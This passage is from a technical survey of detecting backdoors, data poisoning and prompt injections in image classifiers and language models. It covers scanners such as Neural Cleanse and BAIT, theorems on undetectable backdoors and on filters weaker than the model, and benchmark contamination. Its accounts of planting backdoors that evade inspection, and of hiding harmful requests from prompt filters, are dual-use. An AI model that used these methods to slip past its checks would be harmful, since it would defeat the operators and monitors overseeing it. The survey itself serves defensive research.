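- Measure how well two clusters fit the data, using a standard statistic called the silhouette score. A high score suggests poisoning.
- Train a new model without the suspicious cluster and use it to classify that cluster. If it labels most of the supposed speed limit signs as stop signs, someone has probably mislabelled them.

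In tests on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the algorithm clustered poisoned examples separately from legitimate ones more than 99% of the time. It also worked on some classes that had natural subgroups.

Both detectors rely on poisoned and clean examples separating inside the model. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on an attack that produces little separation. The poisoned class contained 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The test favoured the detector by limiting the search to that class and letting it flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes, it found none of the poisoned images, and in the best case it found almost half of them. Flagging 135 images at random would have found about 17.

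Subtle triggers can cause the same problem. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives an example in which changing a single pixel in CIFAR-10 images left poisoned and clean examples too close together for one clustering method to separate. Tran and colleagues did find single-pixel backdoors in the same dataset, so detection does not depend on the trigger alone.

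### Weight analysis

In weight analysis, the inspector searches a model's weights for traces of a backdoor without running the model. In the most direct version, the inspector collects many reference models of the same design, some clean and some with backdoors, and calculates features of each, such as the average, spread and largest values of the weights in each layer. A classifier then learns which features distinguish the two groups. The features should not depend on the order of the neurons in a layer, because reordering neurons along with their connections does not change what the model does.

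An inspector without reference models can look for anomalies within a single model. For example, the weights leading to one output class might be much larger than those leading to the others. But a class can also have unusual weights because its training images were rare or especially easy to recognise.

Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis was fast, needed little compute, and worked best on small models when reference models were available. On large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to detect statistically. Training the reference models can also take a lot of compute, so an inspector could train hundreds of small image classifiers but not hundreds of large language models. And a detector trained on only certain kinds of backdoor may miss others, which is another case of distribution shift.

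The task is easier if the suspected tampering happened during fine-tuning and the original model is public, because the inspector can focus on what changed. Many developers share fine-tuned models as *adapters*, small sets of additional weights that attach to a common base model. Recent research on such changes includes *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) and PEFTGuard, a detector for backdoored adapters. Examining only the changes does not help if the backdoor was already in the base model.

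### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's outputs to find an input change that could be a trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known version for image classifiers. It relies on the shortcut that a backdoor creates. Making a model classify any image as a "speed limit" sign normally requires large changes to the image, but a small sticker is enough if the model has a backdoor.

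The detector treats each class in turn as the attacker's possible target. It looks for a pattern of colours Δ and a mask *m*, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Applying them to an image *x* gives

A(*x*, *m*, Δ) = (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·Δ.

Where the mask is 0 the pixel stays the same, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. For target class *t*, the detector uses clean images *x* to solve

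min over *m*, Δ of ℓ(*t*, *f*(A(*x*, *m*, Δ))) + λ|*m*|.

Here *f* is the classifier, and the loss ℓ is small when the classifier assigns the altered image to class *t*. The second term, |*m*|, measures the trigger's size by summing the mask's values. The constant λ sets the weight given to size, and the software adjusts it so that the trigger still works on more than 99% of the clean images.

This produces one candidate trigger per class, whether or not the model has a backdoor. The detector therefore checks whether any candidate is abnormally small. It calculates the median size and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from that median. The anomaly index is

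|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. The detector flags a class if its trigger is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

Suppose a model has seven classes with trigger sizes 20, 90, 95, 98, 100, 105 and 110. The median is 98. The distances from it are 78, 8, 3, 0, 2, 7 and 12, and their median, the MAD, is 7. The first class has an index of 78 / (1.4826 × 7), or about 7.5, and the detector flags it. The class with size 90 has an index of only 0.8.

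A class can also stand out because the others happen to be alike. If a clean model had sizes 90, 96, 97, 98, 99, 100 and 101, the median would again be 98 but the MAD would be only 2. The class with size 90 would have an index of 2.7, causing a false alarm. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) found that the threshold of 2 sometimes led to very high false-positive rates.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored image classifiers and their clean versions. The attackers controlled the training, and their triggers covered about 1% to 7% of the image. Every backdoored model had an index above 3, and every clean one had an index below 2. However, in a backdoored face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, the detector flagged the real target and 23 classes the attackers had not targeted. If the sizes followed a bell curve, about 29 classes would fall below the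 threshold by chance, but the clean version of this model had none below it.

Trigger inversion requires a set of correctly labelled clean images and a lot of computing time. Inspecting the face-recognition model took about 15 seconds per class on one GPU, or 5.2 hours in total. Abandoning unpromising classes early reduced this to 1.3 hours, but a full analysis of the most complex models could take 17 days. Reese and colleagues still judged trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, especially as the models grew larger.

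The search can also miss a trigger that exists. *Pick your Poison* (2023) notes that the search can settle on a poor solution and miss even the patch-shaped triggers it was designed to find. Other triggers have no fixed shape, such as a change in the style of the whole image. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) that methods looking for a static pattern miss these triggers. A scan that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean. Theorists have also proved that some backdoors are impossible to find in practice.

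### Natural trojans

Models can also develop shortcuts without an attacker. If almost every picture of a cow in the training data also shows grass, a model may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts *natural trojans*. An attacker who discovers one can exploit it just as they would a planted backdoor.

Trigger inversion finds natural trojans because it looks for small changes that force one output, whether or not an attacker planted them. In one case from *Pick your Poison*, Neural Cleanse produced a highly effective trigger for the aeroplane class, which nobody had poisoned. The trigger looked like an aeroplane, so adding it to other images made the model classify them as aeroplanes.

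Whether this is a false alarm depends on the purpose of the scan. The result would mislead someone investigating a supplier for sabotage, but a carmaker choosing a vision system would want to know that a small patch can change its output, even if the cause was poor training data. Wang, Yao and colleagues make a similar point about the classes they flagged that no one had tampered with, which were more vulnerable than the rest.

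Inspecting the training data might show whether anyone planted a shortcut, but activation clustering is poor at recognising images that exploit a natural shortcut. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) compared sets of clean images with sets that also contained images carrying natural triggers. The two groups' silhouette scores overlapped, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the mixed ones.

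### Why language models are harder to scan

Trigger inversion is practical for image classifiers because there are few possible targets and pixels can be changed gradually. Shen, Cheng and colleagues explain in *BAIT* (2025) that neither is true of language models. A classifier with ten classes has ten possible targets, while a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible outputs of seven tokens. The search for a trigger is also harder because text is discrete. Software can make a pixel slightly brighter and test whether that helps, but it can only replace one word with another.

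The inspector could search for the trigger and the output together, but each change to the trigger can undo progress on the output. Shen and colleagues adapted five search methods to do this. The adapted methods had an average ROC-AUC of about 0.61 for distinguishing backdoored models from clean ones, not much better than guessing.

### Scanning for the attacker's output

BAIT looks for the attacker's output rather than the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence is likely to complete it when given its first word, even without the trigger, and BAIT relies on this side effect. Suppose 1% of the training responses are the attacker's sentence, and only one in 10,000 of the others starts with the same word. Then about 99% of the responses that start with that word are the attacker's, so the model learns to follow it with the rest of the sentence.

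The scanner tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first word. It adds the token after each of 20 harmless prompts and averages the model's probabilities for the next token. It then follows the most promising continuation for up to 20 tokens, abandoning any path where the model is too uncertain. The score is the average probability along the path, and a model that scores above 0.9 counts as backdoored. For example, probabilities of 0.96, 0.99 and 0.93 after the first word would give a score of 0.96.

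Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models, most of which they had fine-tuned themselves, covering six types of attack. On the 122 models in the main comparison, BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98. It needs only output token probabilities, not the weights. It also identified three backdoored OpenAI models that the researchers had fine-tuned through the company's online interface.

BAIT's main limitation is that it looks for an output that stays largely the same across prompts. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code produces different text each time, so there may be no single sentence to find. Scanning time also grows with vocabulary size, averaging about five minutes for a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 40 minutes for one with 256,000.

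### Recovering triggers from memorised data

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that takes advantage of *memorisation*, a model's tendency to reproduce parts of its training data. It has four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 combinations of settings, such as how random the output should be. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
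2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs, which greatly reduces the number of possible triggers.
3. It puts each candidate before a few ordinary prompts and measures three things: how much attention the rest of the prompt pays to the candidate, how unpredictable the output is, and how likely the model's normal answer remains. A real trigger should lower all three. The scanner adds them with fixed weights and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals.
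4. It checks whether any of the ten substantially changes the model's responses.

The scanner does not need the exact trigger, because backdoors in language models often respond to inexact versions of it. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the trigger could also activate a backdoor.

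The test set contained 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and 13 clean ones. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed sentence, with no false alarms on the clean models. It also detected five of the six that had learned to write insecure code, though for one of those five, the trigger it found did not resemble the real one.

These results are promising, but the test was narrow. Bullwinkel and colleagues had made 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves, many of them variants of the same few base models with the same trigger. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which may have made memorisation unusually strong. There were no false alarms in 13 clean models, but with so small a sample the actual false-positive rate could be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. If one model in 1,000 on a public repository had a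 backdoor, even a 1% false-positive rate would make more than 90% of alarms false.

The scanner also depends on the type of backdoor more than its first three steps suggest. Its final step used one measure for repeated sentences and another for insecure code, and the researchers weighted the three signals in step 3 differently for each task. An inspector who did not know what kind of harm to expect would need more measures. In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft says the scanner needs access to the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. The company recommends using it as one part of a broader defence.

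Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners on their fixed-sentence models. BAIT detected 77% of the backdoored Llama models, compared with 83% for their own scanner. However, it often scored other strings higher than the attacker's sentence and needed a language model to judge which looked suspicious. ICLScan, published in 2025, puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model adopts it, on the theory that backdoored models do so more readily. It detected 42% of the same Llama models, even though it was given the attacker's sentence.

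### Triggers based on meaning

*Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors triggered by a topic, a grammatical structure or a style of writing rather than a particular string. For example, a model might behave differently whenever a conversation is about an election, whatever words the user chooses. A scanner may then have no recurring string to recover.

A backdoor's trigger is difficult to find even when the inspector knows what the backdoor does. In 2025 Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for changes to a model's activations that would produce a known harmful action, then interpreted those changes to work out what might cause them in practice. They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

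Finding the trigger seems to be the hard part, since its effects inside the model can be easy to see. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one billion and eight billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers broke the models' activations into separate features, some of which distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly. But they already knew the trigger and could make as many examples as they needed, which an inspector who doesn't know the trigger cannot do.

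*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a method for finding a clue to a backdoor's trigger rather than the exact trigger. In one test, the trigger was a pair of lines from the apothecary scene in *Romeo and Juliet*, which made the model stop following its safety training. The method pointed to role-play as an archaic character, but none of the prompts it suggested activated the backdoor. A person would still have to work out the passage from that clue or reject the model on suspicion alone.

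## What theory proves about the limits of detection

A proof about detection can cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet, whereas a test covers only the attacks that someone tried. But the proof's assumptions may not hold for the system an operator runs. The best-known proofs concern altered images, backdoored models and filters for language models.

### Detecting altered images is nearly as hard as classifying them

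*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that the two tasks are closer in difficulty than they seem. Detection seems easier because a detector only has to flag that something is wrong with a stop sign, without identifying it as a stop sign.

The proof treats a classifier and its detector as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on an image *x* at distance ε if it labels *x* correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the right label or rejects it. Given a system that fails this test on a share β of images, Tramèr constructed a classifier that never rejects anything and fails on at most a share β at distance ε/2. Suppose an attacker has moved *x* by at most ε/2, producing *x̂*. The new classifier works in two steps:

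1. It runs the original system on *x̂* and uses the label if there is one.
2. If the system rejects *x̂*, it searches all images within ε/2 of *x̂* for one that the system accepts, and uses that label.

If the original system is robust on *x*, the search must succeed, because *x* itself is within range and the system accepts it. Any other accepted image *x′* also has the right label, because

d(*x*, *x′*) ≤ d(*x*, *x̂*) + d(*x̂*, *x′*) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

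and the system never gives a wrong label within ε of *x*. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle: a code that can detect four wrong digits can correct two.

The search would take far too long with a real neural network, so the construction is impractical as a product, but it can be used to check published claims. A system's robust error is at most the sum of its false-positive rate, the share of attacks it misses and its ordinary classification error. For a detector that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. A classifier should therefore be able to reach 56% robust accuracy against changes half as large, but the best one Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

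Tramèr applied this check to 14 detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Those 12 included feature squeezing and the activation test by Lee and colleagues. The table compares four of the detectors on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

| Detector | Images | Robust accuracy implied by the detector's results | Best classifier at half the distance |
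|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 67% | 54% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 59% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 56% | 10% |

Either the designers of these detectors had unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification, or they had tested them against attacks that were too weak. Tramèr favoured the second explanation because most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks. Researchers had also broken many earlier detectors, including the ten in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017).

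The argument has a gap because very slow classifiers might be easier to make robust than fast ones. Tramèr doubted this because the main limit on robustness seemed to be training data, and the construction needs no more data than the original detector. Results for defences with mathematically guaranteed accuracy also fit the theorem well. On CIFAR-10, one such detector had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% against pixel changes of up to 8/255, and a classifier had 39% against changes of up to 4/255.

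A buyer can use the same check if the vendor states the size of the changes and the error rates at a fixed threshold, not only a ROC-AUC. The check doesn't work for stickers and other patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't satisfy the inequality in the proof. It is also little help with prompt injection, where attackers can add as much text as they like.

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) criticises the error measure because it doesn't penalise a detector for rejecting inputs with even tiny changes. A system that rejected every photograph with slight camera noise could count as robust. The measure therefore makes detectors look better than they are, but this doesn't undermine the theorem, which would also apply to a detector that met a stricter standard.

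### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a better scanner cannot always find a backdoor that another scanner missed. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells applicants small changes to their applications that guarantee approval. The bank wants to know whether its model contains a backdoor.

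In the paper, a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish backdoored models from honestly trained ones much better than guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The paper's two main constructions hide the backdoor from different kinds of inspector.

One backdoor works for any classifier and relies on digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a signature check to the model, and only an input with a valid signature activates the backdoor. To find such an input, an inspector would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. Trigger inversion therefore could not recover this trigger, even with access to the weights. But an inspector who read the weights might notice the signature check, so the backdoor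 is undetectable only to someone limited to sending queries.

The other construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed during training. The company draws these weights from a distribution that looks like random noise but has a regular pattern along one secret direction. Anyone who knows the direction can reverse the model's decision with a small change to the input. Finding the pattern without knowing the direction would require solving mathematical problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that also underpin modern encryption. The backdoor would remain even if the bank verified that the company ran the right program on the right data, because the company tampered only with the random weights.

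Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. But their proof for inspectors with full access covers only networks with some untrained layers, and most modern networks train all their layers. The lattice-based backdoor may also be of little use to its owner. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that an attacker without the secret can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as the backdoor's.

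In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the construction with ordinary numerical software. Their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models, but their implementation does not reproduce the link to lattice problems that would rule out detection by better tests.

Other researchers have tried to extend the result to more realistic models:

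- Bogdanov and colleagues proved that even unlimited computing power gives an inspector only a small advantage for one class of deep networks. These need a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, later layers that roughly preserve distances, and whole-number inputs. The backdoor produces nearly identical outputs for inputs that are far apart, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.
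- In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis and colleagues cover a wider range of networks and suggest how to extend the method to language models. Their proof assumes that honest developers also scramble their models with a cryptographic technique that is still far too slow for practical use.
- Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, planted backdoors in standard pre-trained image classifiers, simulating a supplier with full control of the weights. The attack success rate on CIFAR-10 images with the trigger was above 93%, and accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points across the datasets. Three detectors, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing.

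The last of these comes closest to models in actual use, but its proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original with random noise added. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) objects that ordinary training would not produce this copy. If honest suppliers never add such noise, an inspector could treat it as suspicious. Choudhary and colleagues reply in effect that a sound detector should not reject a model that works properly. That is reasonable for a public repository, but a cautious buyer might reject the model anyway. Eggen and colleagues built their own backdoor for modern image classifiers, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable, and they assume the inspector has no clean model for comparison.

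A buyer who distrusts a supplier therefore can't rely on a clean scan, however good the scanner. But the buyer can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add 27 and 58, the buyer picks a random number *u*, has the program compute 27 + *u* and 58 − *u*, then has it add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives 85.

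The trick works because addition has a known structure that lets the user replace one question with several random ones. The 2024 paper proves similar results when the correct answers are close to certain functions, such as linear functions and polynomials. Nobody has shown that recognising stop signs has such a structure.

An operator can also look for the trigger when it arrives in an input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, 2024) studies this defense when the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. It proves that efficient detection is possible for decision trees of moderate size but, under cryptographic assumptions, not for computer circuits in general. These results do not settle whether efficient detection is possible for the large neural networks that companies use.

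### Filters with less computing power than the model

Operators want a filter to be much cheaper than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that this difference in computing power can be enough to defeat any prompt filter. Their proof relies on *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to create but slow to solve. A standard example asks for

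*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

the remainder after squaring *r* repeatedly, *t* times, and dividing by *n*. The puzzle's creator knows the prime factors of *n* and can use them as a shortcut. Cryptographers believe that everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, so extra processors don't help.

The theorem applies to a filter that runs much faster than the language model and has no access to its internals. Under the theorem's assumptions, there is a model, and a way to write prompts that make it produce harmful output, such that no such filter can distinguish those prompts from harmless ones. The proof hides the harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter does not. The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist, that harmless users send a wide variety of prompts, and that the filter must let nearly all of those prompts through.

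The theorem shows only that at least one such model exists. Ball and colleagues built one that looks for hidden puzzles and carries out what it finds, and they acknowledge that it "may exhibit contrived behavior". The theorem rules out a filter that uses much less computation than the model and is safe to attach to every model, which would matter to a regulator that wanted to require one standard filter for the whole industry. It does not support the broader conclusion in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) that the result should hold for any system that relies on filters.

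The final version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), adds small experiments with real models. Two open filters missed many known jailbreaks, and disguising the prompts usually made them miss more. These results show that a gap in ability between filter and model can matter in practice, but not that these attacks are undetectable, since a better filter of the same size might learn to recognise the disguises.

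A separate theorem covers filters that check the output for harm that is very hard to recognise, including filters with more computing power than the model. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They note that output filtering is trivial where harm is easy to recognise.

The prompt-filter theorem gives operators a reason not to let a small text classifier make the final decision alone. It also exposes a weakness in cascades. If a small first stage sends on 10% of harmless prompts and can't distinguish a certain attack from them, it will send on only about 10% of those attacks too, so the cascade will miss about 90% of them however good the second stage is. The theorem doesn't cover a probe, because a probe reads the model's own calculations, or a judge with as much computing power as the model. But it doesn't guarantee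 that either will work.

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves that for any classification task a model can learn with limited resources, there is an attack that beats every much weaker defender, a defence that withstands every much weaker attacker, or both. "Much weaker" means having less than roughly the square root of the other side's resources. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, the paper also proves that for some tasks with many valid answers, a defender can do better by using extra computation after seeing the input. This second result supports giving a detector more time on suspicious requests, although the proof covers only specially constructed tasks.

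### When an attack and a legitimate request look the same

A detector can also fail for lack of information, however much computing power it has. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) proves that an agent cannot distinguish an attack from an appropriate action if it sees exactly the same information in both situations. Suppose the invoice message from the earlier example says that the user has already approved the payment. If the assistant sees the same text whether or not that is true, and blocks such payments with probability *p*, it stops a share *p* of the attacks and also a share *p* of the legitimate payments. Its recall on these cases equals its false-positive rate, which is no better than guessing.

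If a trusted system can confirm whether the user approved the payment, the two situations no longer look the same and the theorem does not apply. This supports recording where each piece of content came from and checking permissions outside the text. The theorem doesn't show how often such situations look the same, which depends on what the assistant can verify and what the attacker controls.

Some other impossibility results for prompt injection are less relevant to detectors. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) concerns defences that rewrite prompts smoothly while leaving safe ones unchanged, and excludes systems that can reject a prompt. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that models that represent instructions and data the same way cannot guarantee resistance to every injection, although training can improve their average performance.

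### What more testing can settle

All these limits concern the worst case, and many attackers are much weaker than that. The people who evaded the commercial phishing detector used simple methods, and a detector that stops simple methods can prevent a lot of harm. Testing can measure how much harm it prevents, estimate false-positive rates, delays and costs on an operator's own traffic, or reveal that a supposedly robust detector fails. The theorems also don't rule out limiting the damage that a successful attack can do.

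More testing can't show that a model from an untrusted supplier has no backdoor. If a bank tries one million randomly chosen loan applications and finds no wrong decisions, it can be 95% confident that the error rate on such applications is below about three in a million. The bank learns almost nothing from this about an applicant who has bought the trigger, because that applicant's input is not random. Testing also can't prove the cryptographic assumptions behind the theorems. Years of failed attempts to break them are a reason for confidence, but a single success could make some of these backdoors detectable.

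## Comparisons on fixed test sets

Most published detector scores come from fixed test sets. A developer typically collects attacks and harmless texts, trains the detector on part of the collection and tests it on the rest. Both parts come from the same sources, so the test is easier than real use. Fomin (2026) measured the size of this difference in *When Benchmarks Lie*.

### Testing on datasets the detector has never seen

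Fomin pooled 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 samples in total, of which 47% were malicious. The malicious samples included harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract hidden instructions. The harmless ones included office emails and everyday questions. The detectors were linear probes on the activations of four open language models.

The usual method, *cross-validation*, shuffles all the samples, divides them into five parts, and tests each part with a detector trained on the other four. Samples from every dataset therefore appear in both training and testing. *Leave-one-dataset-out* testing trains the detector on all the datasets except one and tests it on that one, repeating this until every dataset has been the test set. Fomin merged two closely related datasets, which left 17 rounds.

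For the probe on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, ROC-AUC fell from 0.996 under cross-validation to 0.912. This means a random harmless sample would outscore a random attack 8.8% of the time, up from 0.4%. Across the four models, ROC-AUC fell by 0.08 to 0.17.

Results also varied widely between datasets. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe caught 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections planted in tool responses, but only 43% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. It wrongly flagged 17% of a set of emails from the energy company Enron and 0.4% of a set of general questions. The probe on the smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B, caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

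One likely reason for the fall is that many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a probe can score well by recognising which dataset a sample came from. Fomin trained a separate classifier on the same activations, and it identified the right dataset 89% of the time. But this can't fully explain the fall, because accuracy also dropped by 12.5 percentage points on datasets that mixed attacks with harmless text. Removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets hardly changed the ROC-AUC, and none of seven standard remedies closed the gap.

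Part of the fall may also come from how the figure is calculated. The 0.912 combines scores from 17 separately trained probes, which may not use the same scale, and the best threshold varied widely between rounds. Some attacks may therefore rank below harmless samples only because a different probe scored them. An operator would have a related problem because they must choose a threshold before seeing the new data.

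Fomin also ran several released detectors on the same samples. Prompt Guard 2 caught 37% of indirect injections and flagged 0.4% of harmless samples. Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for harmful content, caught 27% and flagged 3.0%. Fomin's own probe, at a strict threshold, caught 53% and flagged 3.7%. Llama Guard did better than the probe on plain harmful requests, catching 97% against 65%. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because Fomin had trained it on the other datasets in the pool but ran the released detectors unchanged.

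Results for a language-model judge depended heavily on its prompt. When Fomin gave the same model four differently worded prompts, its recall on indirect injections ranged from 11% (with a false-positive rate of 1.4%) to 93% (with a false-positive rate of 18.9%). Readers can therefore learn little from a single score for "a language model as judge" unless the researcher also publishes the prompt.

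Munirathinam reports a much sharper fall for one of his own detectors, which looks for abrupt changes in writing style within a document. It had an F1 score of 1.0 on synthetic documents that he had generated from templates, and 0 on 50 new business documents that he had not used in designing it. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 equals 1 only if a detector catches every attack and raises no false alarms, and 0 if it catches no attacks. The style detector's F1 of 0 therefore means it missed all 30 attacks in the new documents. Combined with a second new detector and the pattern rules, it caught 22 of the 30 attacks (a recall of 73%) and raised two false alarms on 20 harmless documents, for an F1 of 0.815. A language model had written the new documents too, so even the better result may not carry over to real ones.

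### Whether the ranking carries over

Inflated scores would matter less if they still ranked the detectors correctly. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) checks this with 15 released detectors and two language-model judges on three public benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates an assistant that handles email, banking, travel and workplace chat. τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. BIPIA contains emails, tables and programming answers with planted instructions.

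For the two agent benchmarks, Liu replayed the tool calls that correctly solve each task, without using a language model, and recorded what the tools returned. These outputs were all harmless. Liu then planted published attacks in the underlying data, replayed the same calls, and counted any output that differed from the clean version as injected. The outputs, such as a list of transactions or a product record, are the kind of text that a detector inside an agent would have to check.

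The table gives recall at a 1% false-positive rate for eight of the detectors and both judges. The last column gives the share of harmless τ-bench tasks in which the detector would flag at least one tool output at its default threshold.

| Detector | Recall: AgentDojo | Recall: τ-bench | Recall: BIPIA | Harmless τ-bench tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82% | 100% | 38% | 2% |
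| Wolf Defender | 74% | 91% | 4% | 0% |
| Prismor | 72% | 15% | 4% | 68% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69% | 58% | 10% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 61% | 61% | 32% | 0% |
| Sheltron | 20% | 95% | 57% | 7% |
| PIGuard | 2% | 53% | 95% | 21% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10% | 0.7% | 80% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | 57% | 54% | 15% | 9% |
| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | 55% | 78% | 8% | 10% |

PIGuard had the highest recall on BIPIA and one of the lowest on AgentDojo. Liu compared whole rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, the share of detector pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo. It was 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, meaning they put about 64% of pairs in the same order, but with only 15 detectors a correlation of that size could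 be due to chance.

False-positive rates were more consistent. The rank correlation between the two agent benchmarks was 0.67, so about 83% of pairs kept their order. However, false alarms on ordinary prose poorly predicted false alarms on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged about 1% of business emails but 30% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, enough to interrupt 69% of the tasks. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message that said only that a password had been updated.

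The AgentDojo recall figures are less precise than they look. Liu set each threshold on the same harmless outputs used in the test, which favours the detectors. The 585 harmless outputs appear to be about 195 distinct ones, each counted once for each of three attack templates. A 1% false-positive rate therefore allows only one or two distinct false alarms, so a single unusual output could change a detector's recall considerably. Large differences, such as 82% against 2%, are still informative, but the difference between Wolf Defender and Prismor is not.

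### What the detectors had trained on

A test is *contaminated* if the detector's training data included the test's material or something very close to it. Liu searched PIGuard's published training data for exact copies of material from the benchmarks. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. Liu found 65 of the 75 text attacks in the training half and 31% of BIPIA's clean emails, but none of the attacks in the test half. Liu's main results use only the test half, so PIGuard had not seen those particular attacks.

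Even so, PIGuard had trained on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, with the same kinds of instructions planted in the same kinds of documents. Its recall was 97.9% on attacks from both halves and 95.1% on the unseen half alone. Memorising individual attacks therefore explains little of its success, though familiarity with the form of the documents could explain much more.

PIGuard's training data contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts and not inside tool outputs. When Liu planted all 62 in τ-bench product names, PIGuard caught 52% of the outputs with an attack from its training data and 56% of those with one of the other nine, so training on an attack's wording did not help when the surrounding text was new.

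Horizon-Labs fits the same explanation. It had trained on injections planted in documents and tool responses, and it was the best detector on both agent benchmarks, even though Liu found no attacks from the three benchmarks or InjecAgent in the five public training sources checked. In another test, removing the field names from AgentDojo's outputs cut PIGuard's false-positive rate at the default threshold from 20% to 7% and barely changed recall.

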